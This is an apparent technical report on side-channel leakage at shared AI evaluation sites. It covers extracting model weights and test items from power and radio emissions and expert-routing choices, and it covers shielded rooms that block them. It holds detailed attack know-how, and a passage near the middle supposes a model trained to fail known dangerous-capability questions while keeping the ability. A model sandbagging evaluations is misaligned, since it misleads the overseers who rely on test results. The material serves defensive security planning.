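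Horvath and colleagues' main improvement was to use the parallel work instead of treating it all as noise. One matrix instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so they added up the predicted bit flips for all 16. The paper gives averages of both 100,000 and 300,000 traces per weight. It contrasts these with the millions in *BarraCUDA*, but the earlier attack on the same type of board had also averaged about 300,000. A weight in an image network multiplies one part of the picture after another, so it affects the trace at several moments. Combining the signals from three of these moments gave a clearer gain, identifying one weight after about 10,000 traces.

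Each result in a register depended on four 8-bit weights, and guessing all four together would mean trying about 4 billion combinations. They also set three of the four inputs to zero, which left only one weight to guess, with 256 possible values.

### A language model at one metre

*Kraken* also includes the only published attempt to recover a language model's weights from a distance. The target was Llama 3.2 1B, a public model with about a billion weights, running on an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card. An antenna 100 cm from the chip picked up its emissions through a glass panel and fed a software-controlled radio tuned to the card's core clock at 2,565 MHz. Horvath and colleagues ran 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, recording 2 million traces. Averaging the repeats improved the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 27 dB.

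On this card, a register changes only after the matrix unit has added up eight products, so each change depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed the attacker knew seven of them, and they tried to find the eighth. It had 5,106 possible values, because the weights in that layer fall within a limited range.

They tested one weight in each of three matrices. The true value ranked first among the candidates in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Random ranking would put the true value in the top twelve only about once in 425 tries, so this is good evidence that the weights affect the radio signal at one metre. However, an attacker would not know which candidate was correct, and choosing the top one each time would have given one correct weight and two wrong ones.

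Half as many traces gave better results at 25 cm without the glass. Horvath and colleagues expect that more traces would improve the results at a metre, but say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

An attacker could collect that many traces in under six hours from a model writing 100 tokens a second. The bigger difficulty is that seven of the eight weights were already known, whereas a real attacker starts with none. If all eight are unknown 16-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ combinations, too many for any computer to try.

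### What stands in the way of a whole model

Every node in a layer receives the same inputs, so an attacker can search one set of traces for many different weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues tested a layer of 512 nodes with 784 weights each and found that they didn't need new traces for each node. They also expect the number of traces to stay about the same for deeper layers, at least when each guess involves only one weight. Multiplying the traces needed for one weight by the number of weights therefore overestimates the traces needed to steal a model. For 70 billion weights at 300,000 traces each, that method gives 21 quadrillion traces.

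The computing grows with the number of weights, because the attacker has to test guesses for every one. At six minutes per weight, a network of 5 million weights would keep one graphics card busy for about 57 years, and a 70-billion-weight model would take about 800,000 years. The work divides easily among many cards, and faster cards would shorten it, so the computing time alone might not rule out an attack by a state with a large data centre. But these estimates hold only if every guess is as easy as those in *BarraCUDA*'s first layers and the traces are just as clear.

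The traces would be much less clear if the attacker had to record the whole chip at once. Brosch and colleagues simulated a row of units that multiply the same input by different weights, with no other noise. The signal from one unit was nearly lost once more than 16 units worked together. If the units vary independently, the attacker needs roughly 16 times as many traces for 16 units as for one. An H200 at full speed does roughly 200,000 multiplications per clock cycle. Many of these share a weight, and the method in *Kraken* exploits some of this sharing, so the attacker would need less than 200,000 times as many traces as for one unit, but the increase would still be very large.

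A probe over one part of the chip avoids much of this noise, and Brosch and colleagues conclude that highly parallel accelerators call for such local measurements. But the probe doesn't cover the rest of the chip. Nvidia's processors are built from blocks called streaming multiprocessors, of which the Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano eight and an H200 132. A model too big for one accelerator is also spread over several, each holding some of the weights. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues suggest using several probes on a large processor, which adds to the cost.

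A language model's fixed embeddings are another obstacle. An attacker can set most of an image network's input pixels to zero, but cannot change one number in a word's embedding while keeping the others the same. Fixed embeddings also rule out a shortcut that Horvath and colleagues describe, which would reduce the 2¹²⁸ combinations to about 22 trillion (roughly 2⁴⁴). It requires the attacker to vary one input and hold the other seven constant, so that those seven together add the same unknown amount to every sum. The attacker might instead have to force values inside the chip with a laser, or pick up individual multiplications inside the matrix unit, whose exact order of additions is not public.

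Knowing the order of the additions also matters outside the matrix unit. *BarraCUDA* could predict bit flips only after taking apart Nvidia's compiled software to see which products it added first. This was possible because anyone can download that software. A leading developer's private code would be harder to get, though the test owner might legitimately ask for it to check that the evaluation is genuine.

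Small errors can ruin a copy, because mistakes in one layer's weights carry over into the next. In simulations by Horváth and colleagues, the image network MobileNet kept 80% accuracy only if the recovered weights had a correlation of at least 0.9995 with the originals. The best extraction they knew of reached 0.9975. Another network, DenseNet-121, tolerated a correlation of 0.997 although it had over four times as many layers, so depth alone does not determine how fragile a copy is. Exact recovery would solve the problem, but *Guess My Weight* achieved it for only one weight.

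A thief may not need an exact copy, though. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of them. Rakin thinks attackers should aim for coarser facts, such as which weights are zero, how many bits each one has, and whether it is positive or negative. They could then use these facts to help train a copy that behaves like the original. They would also need training data, and at a shared site the most useful data would be the model's answers. The test owner doesn't get those answers if only a score leaves the room.

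### Adapters and compressed weights

An attacker has fewer weights to recover if the only secret is an adapter on a public model. Many developers make adapters by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has about 131,000, or 128 times fewer. The attacker also knows the architecture, the embeddings and probably the software.

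Even so, recovering an adapter may take a great deal of computation. Horvath and colleagues say that 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight would not stop an attacker with enough computing power. For an adapter of 50 million weights, that is about 9 × 10²⁰ guesses. Checking each guess against 4,000 averaged traces, with two operations per trace, would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. An attacker who refined coarse guesses in stages, as in *Guess My Weight*, might need far fewer guesses. But the calculation also assumes that the attacker has found a way round the fixed embeddings.

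Developers often merge the adapter into the original weights before running the model, which might help the attacker. Each merged weight is likely to be close to its public value, so there are fewer candidates to try, and the seven neighbouring weights that *Kraken* assumed were known would be known at least roughly. For a rank-16 adapter, 16 suitable rows and 16 suitable columns of changes would also in principle determine the rest of the matrix, although rounding would make the result less exact. No published experiment has tested this.

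The same reasoning could apply to a private model if the test owner already has an earlier version, whether stolen or licensed. The changes between versions might not follow such a simple pattern, but the old weights would still be useful starting guesses.

Developers also compress models by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, an 8-bit weight 256 and a 4-bit weight 16. Horváth and colleagues expect 8-bit formats to make attacks more efficient and to reduce the build-up of errors, since a weight with fewer possible values is easier to recover exactly.

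Quantisation can reveal a little about the weights before an attacker records any trace. The software usually divides the weights into blocks and scales each block by its largest weight. Horvath and colleagues point out that at least one weight in every block must therefore sit at the end of the range, though the attacker doesn't know which one.

Smaller weights don't always make the attack easier, because chips process more of them at once. In *BarraCUDA*, the attacker could guess the Jetson Nano's 16-bit weights one at a time, even in the second layer. The Orin Nano added up four 8-bit products in one step, so from the second layer on the attacker had to guess 32 bits together. Horvath and colleagues recovered two layers of the 16-bit network but only one of the 8-bit network. They suggest waiting until three of the four inputs are zero, so that only one weight affects the sum. Such zeros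 are fairly common in image networks that replace negative numbers with zero between layers, but many language models use smoother functions that rarely give an exact zero.

### What the guards change

Nvidia responded to the findings in *BarraCUDA* by advising users to prevent physical access to the boards, which shared custody does. Without a probe close to the chip, an attacker has to rely on signals from the whole device, where parallel work hides individual weights best. The experiment at one metre shows that some information still gets through, but it used a single gaming card, not a closed rack.

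The guards can keep people from bringing in a probe, but the hardware might already contain one. On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues found that the gap between two capacitors in the power circuit was as good a place for a probe as the surface of the chip. A test owner that supplied the accelerators could perhaps hide a sensor there, much as Soviet technicians hid coils in the embassy's typewriters. The sensor would also need some way to send or store its recordings. A model owner worried about this should bring its own boards, or choose them at random from a large stock and have some taken apart.

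The test owner knows the questions even under shared custody. How much this helps in recovering weights depends on how many known inputs the test provides. A thousand questions of 300 tokens each contain 300,000 tokens, and if the embeddings are public, the test owner can calculate what each token contributes to the first layer. But the signals from hundreds of tokens overlap during prefill, and a thousand questions give far fewer traces than the 2 million in *Kraken*.

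Decoding produces many more traces, one for each token of the answer. Each new token becomes the next input, so a test owner that sees the answers also knows these inputs. A thousand answers averaging 1,000 tokens add about a million known inputs. An agreement to release only the final score was probably meant to protect other secrets, but it also keeps most of these inputs from the test owner. This protection is weaker for multiple-choice questions and other tests whose answers are easy to predict.

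The test owner could also make the attack easier by writing questions that favor it, for example by repeating certain words across many questions. The model owner can't check for this directly because the questions are secret. A small program that both sides have inspected could run inside the room, check the questions for suspicious repetition, and report only whether it found any. Limiting how often the same question may run would also help.

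The model owner can make its own software harder to attack without relying on the host. Both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* recommend shuffling, which runs the multiplications in a random order so that an attacker can't tell which weight the chip is using at a given moment. They also recommend masking, which combines the secret values with random numbers during the calculation. Both methods slow the model down, which might be unacceptable for a commercial service, but some delay would be tolerable in an evaluation that runs for a day. The test owner would need assurance that the changes don't affect the answers, so the two sides could run public questions with and without them beforehand.

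## Whether leakage could reveal test items and answers

A thousand test items contain far less information than a model's weights, but each item may pass through the chips only once, so an eavesdropper may have only one recording of it. That recording could reveal the item's length, its topic, or its actual wording. A probe on a power cable can probably reveal length, but researchers have recovered wording only with a probe against the circuit board or a spy program on the same machine.

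### Rehearsing instead of repeating

A test item may run only once, so an attacker would have to take most of the repeated measurements beforehand, on a similar machine processing known text. The model owner is best placed to do this because it has its own copy of the model.

Even a single run gives an eavesdropper several chances to read the item. Every token of the answer depends on the whole question, so a 1,000-token answer adds 1,000 signals that the question has influenced. The answer may also paraphrase much of the question. If a second model on the same rack grades the answers, it has to process the answer key, which then leaks in the same way.

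The model owner could also test guesses about the questions after the evaluation. It would run a suspected question on its own copy of the model and compare the leakage recording with the one from the evaluation, much as correlation analysis tests guesses at a weight. This requires a list of suspected questions, and none of the studies described below tried it.

### Lengths and timing

An accelerator draws different current during prefill and decode. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200, including prefill, decode and idling. The aim was to catch hidden training by flagging anything that differed from declared work. Software trained only on decode flagged every five-second segment of prefill, and its alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. The model running on the H200 had only 168 million weights, so the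 boundaries between these activities might be different with a large model.

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* includes an oscilloscope recording from a small computer in which the phases are visible to the naked eye, with one long block for prefill and then a separate block for each further token. Horvath and colleagues also found that the number of generated tokens affects the radio signal from a gaming graphics card.

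*PAGE404* (2026) describes how an attacker can turn such timings into lengths. The attacker first measures how long the model takes with prompts of various lengths, then looks for the start and end of each phase in the victim's run. This assumes the attacker knows which model is running and that the model handles one prompt at a time. *PAGE404* obtained its timings through software, from delays in moving memory pages, but the same calculation would work with timings taken from a recording of the current.

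The length of a model's output can reveal information about its content. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work in which the number of output tokens revealed the target language of a translation or the category a model had chosen. In a safety test, a refusal may take two sentences while a harmful answer runs to several pages. A host that knows only the lengths could estimate how often the model refused before the parties have agreed to release a score.

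The eavesdropper could also use lengths to identify questions it already has. If it can sort questions into 20 lengths, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten lengths. The lengths of ten consecutive questions would therefore be enough to recognise part of a public benchmark, provided the parties ran it in its published order. Lengths reveal almost nothing about the wording of a new question, and batching hides most lengths.

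### Topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether a network eavesdropper could tell what someone was asking a chatbot from encrypted traffic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets in each reply, their software separated the money-laundering questions from the rest almost perfectly for 17 of the models.

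A shared site sends no such packets. Packet size, the more useful clue for most models, has no obvious counterpart in a power recording, but timing does. Timing can vary with the text in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them, so predictable passages come out faster. The parties could turn speculative decoding off. McDonald and Bar Or also looked for a single topic chosen in advance, which is easier than working out the topic of an unknown test item.

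Mixture-of-experts models are a greater concern because the text determines which weights the chips use. Each layer of such a model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) notes that many leading models now have hundreds of experts, spread over different devices.

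Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, studied what these choices reveal. During prefill, the software groups the tokens by expert and runs each expert once on its whole group, so an observer can learn at most how many tokens each expert received (the "expert load"). Using only these counts, the researchers tried to identify which of 116 illnesses appeared in an invented patient's prompt to DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts per layer. They were right 99.9% of the time when the prompts followed a short, known template and 56.5% of the time when the prompts were short and free-form, compared with the 0.9% expected from guessing. With a model that had only four experts per layer, accuracy on the free-form prompts fell to 9.5%.

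The effect extends beyond English text. *CipherGenome* (2026) used expert loads to tell which of 16 groups of organisms a stretch of DNA came from, with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Padding the loads reduced accuracy to nearly chance.

Test items often follow a template, such as a fixed instruction followed by a question and four options. A model owner who knows the template can practise on its own items in the same format. The test owner could make this harder by varying the wording, though that might also change the scores.

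### Words from a small computer

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recovered a language model's output from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions, which they believe nobody had done before. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a palm-sized computer, and placed a small magnetic probe against the underside of the board, directly behind the processor.

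They targeted the last step in producing a token. By then the model has condensed everything it has read and written into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

Here h is the hidden state, W is the table, and z is a list of 128,256 scores, one per token. The model then picks a token with a high score. The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, and the emissions during that time depend on h.

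The simplest attack identified a word directly from a recording. Alhalawani and colleagues prompted the model to output "hello" followed by one of 50 words, many of them medical. They made 120,750 recordings and turned each into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong the signal is at each frequency over time. An image classifier trained on 70% of the spectrograms identified the second word in the held-back test recordings with 97.2% accuracy, against 2% for guessing. Networks that worked on the raw recordings scored only 5 to 7%.

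This classifier can only choose among its 50 words. When the model produced a medical word outside the list, the classifier often chose one of the 50 with high confidence. An eavesdropper would get the word wrong but could still learn that the subject was medical.

To go beyond a fixed list, they trained other software to estimate the hidden state from the recording. They then multiplied the estimate by this model's table W, which anyone can download, and ranked the whole vocabulary. For the 50 words used in training, the right token came first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words not used in training, the right token was among the top 100 of about 128,000 in 67% of cases, after they improved the training.

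This leak is real, but it is far from enough to read the text. The same version of the software almost never put a word it had not been trained on in its top five. Identifying a token takes 17 bits, and a list of 100 candidates still leaves nearly 7 to find. An attacker might give the candidate lists for a whole sentence to another language model and ask for the most plausible reading, but Alhalawani and colleagues did not try this.

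### Working back to the prompt

The model owner at a shared site would care more about the question than the answer. The hidden state depends on the whole prompt, so Alhalawani and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from it. Training this model required no extra recordings, because they could run about 2.7 million prompts through the public model and save the hidden states directly.

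The test used 1,024 prompts, with hidden states estimated from the probe's recordings. The method recovered the secret word in 88.7% of cases. For a prompt asking the model to say "hello pregnancy", it produced "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim". In other cases it turned "influenza" into "influen" and "sadness" into "sleep".

The test prompts differed only in the secret word. Their exact phrasing was new to the rebuilding model, but the secret word was also the word the prompted model was about to output. A 300-token physics question whose answer is "B" would be a much harder target, and nobody has published a test of one.

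Alhalawani and colleagues tested the attack under favorable conditions. They fixed the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz to keep the timing steady, and they modified the program to send an electrical trigger marking the multiplication, which they used to cut the recordings. They say a real attacker could find the right moment by matching patterns instead, but the reported accuracy comes from recordings cut with the trigger. The training and test recordings were also collected together, and the researchers expect differences between sessions to cause problems.

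A model owner could supply some of this help itself. It knows W even if nobody else does, and it can collect far more practice recordings. The attack on the full vocabulary needed at least 500 recordings per word to work at all and was most accurate with about 2,000. Collecting 2,000 for each of 128,256 tokens would require about 257 million recordings, which one machine producing 100 tokens a second could generate in a month.

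The hardware is a bigger obstacle, because an H200 would need only about a tenth of a millisecond for the multiplication in a model this small, roughly 1/200 of the Raspberry Pi's time, and would normally do it for dozens of answers at once. The useful signal also extended up to about 150 MHz, and the power supply smooths out most changes that fast. Alhalawani and colleagues leave graphics processors for future work.

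Horvath and colleagues looked for traces of the input in the radio signal from a gaming card running the same family of model. They processed 32 copies of the input together to strengthen the signal, and with 50,000 recordings they could tell a fixed input from random ones. This shows that the input affects the signal, but they did not try to work out what the input was.

### Reading text from expert choices

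The choice of experts could reveal text without any need to measure the numbers inside the chip. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of its 24 layers, the router picks 4 of 32 experts for every token. There are 35,960 ways to do that, so one choice can carry up to

log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15.1 bits

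and 24 layers can carry up to 363 bits per token. The router favours some combinations over others, so the true figure is lower. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that it is at most 206 bits. Identifying one token in this model's vocabulary takes less than 18 bits, so the choices could easily contain enough information.

Researchers ran 100 million tokens of web text through a mixture-of-experts model, logged the experts chosen for each token, and trained other networks to reconstruct the text from those choices. A simple network that used the choices for one token at a time got 63.1% of tokens right. A transformer that used the choices for 32 consecutive tokens got 91.2% right on new text.

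This result requires the attacker to know every choice in every layer without error. Nuriyev and Kulp found that random errors reduce the accuracy, but not to zero. They suggest that power draw or radio emissions might reveal the choices, but they did not measure either.

Ding and colleagues used software to detect which experts a model had used. Their spy program ran on the same graphics processor as the model and exploited the translation lookaside buffer, a small memory that holds the addresses the processor has used recently. The program filled this memory with its own addresses, let the model produce one token, and then timed how long it took to reach each expert's weights. The weights of experts the model had just used took less time to reach. The program identified 94.3% of the active experts and recovered 82.5% of the answer's tokens. A similar attack on an ordinary processor recovered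 92.8% of the tokens.

Many of the errors would have mattered little to a thief. When Ding and colleagues used a direct log of the expert choices, their software turned a "house mouse" into a "home mouse" and the Four Seasons Hotel into the "Sixhour Hotel". Accuracy was 93.6% when the practice text resembled the target, but fell to about 70% when the practice text was medical or financial. Practising on all the collections together restored it to 92.6%, so a model owner that didn't know the subject of the test could prepare for many subjects.

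At a shared site, the way a large model is spread across devices might help an eavesdropper. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that when the model's experts sit on different devices, an attacker may only need to see which device is active. But a model that generates 100 tokens a second through 60 layers chooses experts 6,000 times a second. A probe on each accelerator's power cable could in principle follow changes that fast, while a host's meter upstream of the power supplies could not.

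Batching would hide much of the rest. Suppose a model picks 8 of 256 experts for each token and handles 256 answers at once. Each expert then receives eight tokens on average in every layer, and hardly any expert is idle. An eavesdropper might still learn something from these loads but could not easily tell which tokens went to which expert. Even without batching, the questions are partly protected because prefill reveals only loads, but the answers are more exposed because decode handles each answer one token at a time.

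### Private facts from power readings

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, used power measurements to infer private facts contained in text that a model had processed earlier. Some newer models store part of their memory of a conversation in a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that they update with every token. Fu and colleagues asked whether later use of that state reveals information about the earlier text.

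The researchers first programmed a test board to run only the step that reads the state, at a slow 10 MHz. The states came from invented conversations, each containing a private condition and a secret word, with four possibilities for each. In the stricter of two tests, only the state differed between people. The power recordings revealed the condition for 51 of 64 new people and the word for 42, compared with about 16 each by guessing. This took about 6,400 recordings per person, including controls. The chip carried out the same steps in the same order for everyone, so a fixed schedule did not prevent the leak.

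They then moved to an A100, a real data-centre accelerator, and read the whole chip's power draw every 20 milliseconds from its built-in sensor. They tried to infer the ages of 60 synthetic authors whose comments a mixture-of-experts model had read. After reading the comments, the model processed the same eight public tokens repeatedly. The stored comments influenced which experts it chose, and using more experts made the run take longer. The software estimated each author's age from when the power dropped at the end of the run.

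The average error was 7.78 years, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median age, and each author required 320 seconds of measurement. In a more realistic version, an ordinary user account both sent the public requests and read the power, and the error rose to 9.64 years.

Cutting the error by a third provides roughly half a bit of information. If an attacker could extract wording at the same pace, a 300-token test item would take about five weeks. But the signal is slow enough to reach a host's meter, because one run ends about a second later than another. This is the only one of these results in which information about a text's content might pass through the building's power supply. It depends on running many requests against the same stored text, which an evaluation has no reason to do. The parties can prevent it by clearing the model's memory after each item and fixing the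 list of requests in advance.

### What shared custody blocks

Most of these attacks need access that two attentive guards would deny:

| Attack | Access it needed | Position at a shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Kimpson: phases of a run | Probe on the accelerator's power cable | Guards can block the probe, but slow changes still reach the host's meter |
| Horvath and colleagues: effect of the input | Antenna within about a metre of one gaming card | A hidden antenna is possible, but nobody has tested a closed rack |
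| Alhalawani and colleagues: words | Probe against the circuit board | Blocked, unless the hardware contains a sensor |
| Ding and colleagues: illness and answer text | Spy program on the same machine | Blocked, if both sides approve all the software |
| Nuriyev and Kulp: text | Complete record of expert choices | Depends on whether anyone can measure the choices from outside |
| Fu and colleagues: private facts | Power connections of a test board | Blocked |
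| Fu and colleagues: age | Whole-chip power and repeated requests | Blocked, if the parties fix the requests and clear the memory |

The host can expect to learn lengths and timing if the parties run test items one at a time. It could conceivably learn topics too, especially from a mixture-of-experts model with a known question template, but no experiment has recovered them from outside a rack. There is no evidence that wording can leak through a building's power supply or to an antenna across the room.

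A sensor hidden in the hardware would change this, so the test owner has as much reason as the model owner to want the boards chosen at random from a large stock.

The model owner's software is probably a greater threat to the test items than anything the chips give off by accident. It has to read the questions to answer them, so it needs only a covert channel to send them out. This is another reason for both sides to inspect the software.

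### What a leaked test would cost

A leak during the test usually comes too late to change that day's score, but the model owner could train its next model on the leaked items. A good result would then be weak evidence of how that model behaves elsewhere. In a test for dangerous abilities, the model owner could train the model to fail the known questions while keeping the ability, and the test owner might approve a model that it would otherwise have stopped.

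Partial leaks can do similar harm. If the model owner learns only that a third of the test concerns computer intrusion, it can focus its training on that subject. Leaked items may also reveal what the test owner knows about a weapon or a weakness, and replacing the questions cannot undo that disclosure.

The test owner can't tell which items have leaked, and writing a new set for every test is expensive. The test owner might instead write a pool of 10,000 items and draw 1,000 at random for each test, but this only delays the problem. If one whole test leaks, about 100 of its items will appear in the next draw. After five leaked tests, the model owner would have seen about 41% of the pool.

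The test owner can also check scores for signs of a leak. It would randomly divide its questions into two groups of equal difficulty, use one group now, and save the other. If the next model got 90% of 500 used questions right but only 70% of 500 saved ones, the 20-point gap would be strong evidence that it had trained on the used questions, since chance alone would typically produce a gap of two or three points. The gap would not show how the questions leaked, and a careful cheat could keep it small by limiting how many of them the model trained on.

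## Shielded rooms

Replacing a leaked test takes months of work, so the parties would rather stop the signal before it leaves the room. The radio experiments on AI processors worked through air, glass, plaster, wood or concrete, but none worked through a closed metal wall. Governments have used metal enclosures to protect cipher rooms and embassies for decades, and manufacturers sell these enclosures ready-made. Sheet metal blocks radio waves almost perfectly, so the remaining difficulties are slowly changing magnetic fields and the openings needed for people, power, air and water.

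### How metal stops a radio wave

When a radio wave meets a metal wall, it drives currents in the surface. Those currents radiate most of the energy back off the wall, which engineers call reflection. The rest enters the metal, where it drives more currents and turns into heat, which they call absorption. Engineers add up the losses from both in decibels.

Absorption depends on the skin depth, the distance over which the field inside the metal falls to about 37% of its strength:

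δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ is the magnetic permeability, which is high for steel at low frequencies. Each skin depth of metal removes 8.7 dB. MIRI calculates a skin depth of about 7 micrometres for mild steel at 800 MHz, the frequency of the radio channel that carried 100 kilobits per second through concrete. A 1 mm sheet is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs some 1,200 dB. Reflection adds roughly 70 dB.

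A loss of 1,200 dB is far more than any instrument could measure, so in practice any 800 MHz signal that escapes a steel room does so through a gap.

### Slow magnetic fields

The skin depth grows as the frequency falls. At 1 kHz it is about 0.4 mm in typical mild steel, so the same sheet absorbs only about 20 dB, and at 60 Hz it absorbs about 5 dB. Reflection is also weaker near a loop of current, because the field there is almost entirely magnetic and metal reflects a wave mainly by short-circuiting its electric part. A metre from such a loop, reflection adds only about 12 dB at 1 kHz.

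Commercial rooms also shield less well against low-frequency magnetic fields. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, specifies 110 dB of shielding against radio waves from 30 MHz to 1 GHz. Against magnetic fields, it specifies 100 dB at 100 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz. This is a problem for an AI site because most of the varying current in an accelerator's power cable is below 20 kHz.

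Distance makes up for some of this. The magnetic field of a small loop falls with the cube of the distance, so moving a sensor from 1 metre to 10 metres away weakens the signal by 60 dB. Leaving a few metres of empty floor between the rack and the wall is therefore a cheap defence against a coil hidden in the wall.

Slowly varying fields also carry little information, because channel capacity depends on bandwidth. MIRI lists two demonstrations in which malicious software sent data through a shield by varying a processor's load. ODINI reached 40 bits per second at 1.5 metres through a Faraday cage, and MAGNETO reached 5 bits per second at 12.5 cm through a shielding bag. Purpose-built coils reached 100 bits per second through 1 mm of aluminium. These rates are too slow to steal model weights, but at 40 bits per second a thousand test items would leak in about a day and a half. Thicker steel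 helps only a little at these frequencies, so the parties would have to rely mainly on distance and on inspecting the software.

### Why the openings decide the result

How much a crack in a shield leaks depends on its length, even if the crack is too thin to see through. At 1 GHz, a 15 cm crack is half a wavelength long and can radiate about as well as an antenna of that length. Builders therefore weld the seams or clamp them with closely spaced screws. The US Navy's construction command, NAVFAC, specifies screws 75 or 100 mm apart in its model contract for bolted rooms, *TEMPEST Demountable Transportable Modular Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026).

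Doors are harder to seal because they move. A shielded door has rows of springy copper-beryllium fingers that press against the frame on all sides, and a few bent or dirty fingers are enough to leave a gap. NAVFAC calls for testers to open and close a sample door 5,000 times and to hang 46 kg from its outer edge to check for sagging. An open door lets signals through, so guards should not change shifts during a run unless there are two doors with a shielded lobby between them. *MIL-HDBK-419A*, a US military handbook on grounding and shielding, describes metal-lined entrance corridors that weaken signals below 50 MHz even while people are walking through.

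Such a corridor works on the same principle as an air vent. A metal tube can carry a radio wave only if the tube is at least about half a wavelength wide. For a cell of width a, the lowest frequency that gets through is

f_c = c / 2a

where c is the speed of light. This is the cutoff frequency. A wave below the cutoff dies away inside the tube, losing

A = 27.3 × (L/a) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) decibels

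over a depth L. Well below the cutoff, then, every cell width of depth removes about 27 dB. A honeycomb vent is a metal panel made of thousands of such tubes side by side. With cells 4.8 mm (3/16 inch) wide, the cutoff is about 31 GHz. A panel 25 mm deep is a little over five cell widths, so the formula gives about 138 dB at 10 GHz.

Real panels do slightly worse, partly because all the cells leak at once. High Frequency Electronics (2010) gives 120 dB from 100 kHz to 10 GHz for a panel of this size. *MIL-HDBK-419A* recommends using honeycomb only up to a third of its cutoff frequency, or 10.7 GHz for this cell.

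A wire run through a vent tube ruins the tube's shielding, because the two together act like a television cable, which carries waves of any frequency. NAVFAC therefore bans all conductors from these tubes, including the steel strands that strengthen some optical cables.

Metal pipes and ducts can also carry currents away along their outer surfaces, even when no wave gets through the inside. The remedy is to interrupt the metal with a non-conducting section. NAVFAC asks for at least 15 cm of non-conducting pipe, starting within 5 cm of the outside of the shield. For air ducts, ETS-Lindgren's *EMI/RFI Waveguide Air Vents* (2026) recommends a collar of rubber, canvas or wood.

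Glass fibre doesn't conduct, so it can pass through a long, narrow metal tube without a filter. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) notes that engineers have come to accept fibre for carrying data across a shield. However, altered equipment could use the fibre to send a second signal at another wavelength or hide one in the timing of the light. MIRI would convert the light to electricity and back at the boundary, using equipment that the inspecting side controls. A shared evaluation site can avoid the problem by having no data link and letting the parties carry the score out.

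### Cooling a rack inside a metal room

A rack that gives off 40 kilowatts needs about 2.2 cubic metres of cooling air a second if the air warms by 15 °C. NAVFAC limits the pressure drop across honeycomb vents to 5 pascals at an air speed of 3 metres a second. At that speed, the rack needs about 0.74 square metres of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust, or two panels each about 86 cm square. That is manageable for one rack, but a row of large racks would need a large part of a wall.

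Water cooling needs a much smaller opening than air cooling but weakens the shield more. A litre of water a second removes about the same heat and fits through a pipe about 25 mm wide. Filled with air, the pipe would have a cutoff of about 7 GHz. Radio waves are roughly nine times shorter in water, so filling the pipe with water lowers the cutoff to about 0.8 GHz. The core clock that Horvath and colleagues tuned to, at 2,565 MHz, is well above that. A US Army pamphlet, *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and TEMPEST Protection for Facilities*, charts this effect for pipes of different widths.

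Water absorbs radio waves, by about 40 dB per metre at 1 GHz and much more at higher frequencies. Two or three metres of water-filled metal pipe, welded to the shield where it passes through, should therefore be enough to limit leakage. The builders could instead split the flow among tubes 5 mm wide, which raises the cutoff frequency to about 4 GHz. A shielding contractor used to dry air ducts might overlook the effect of the water, so the parties should ask for a measurement with the water running.

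Shielding on the scale of an AI cluster is possible. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility* (2023) describes a shielded site in Cedar Park, Texas, with openings for air, water and fibre and a 6.5-megawatt electricity supply, enough for about fifty of today's largest AI racks. The company says the openings did not weaken the shielding, but it was advertising its own work. MIRI, however, expects that the airflow, heavy power cables and many optical links of AI racks would make 100 dB of shielding difficult to reach.

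### The public standards

The best-known US standard is NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), usually called NSA 94-106, which the agency released after a freedom of information appeal. It covers frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, and builders commonly summarize its radio requirement as 100 dB. Testers put a transmitter inside the room and a receiver outside, then check around the door frame, the ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach. They also take at least one reading for every 17 square metres of surface. The worst reading is the result for the whole room. The room must maintain its performance for five years without anyone retightening the bolts.

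US agencies build rooms for intelligence work to a set of rules called ICD 705. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, these rules often rely on the distance to the fence, and following them does not by itself secure a room against radio leakage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts from ICD 705 but adds a shielded room and requires the shielded racks inside it to meet NSA 94-106, which gives two layers of metal.

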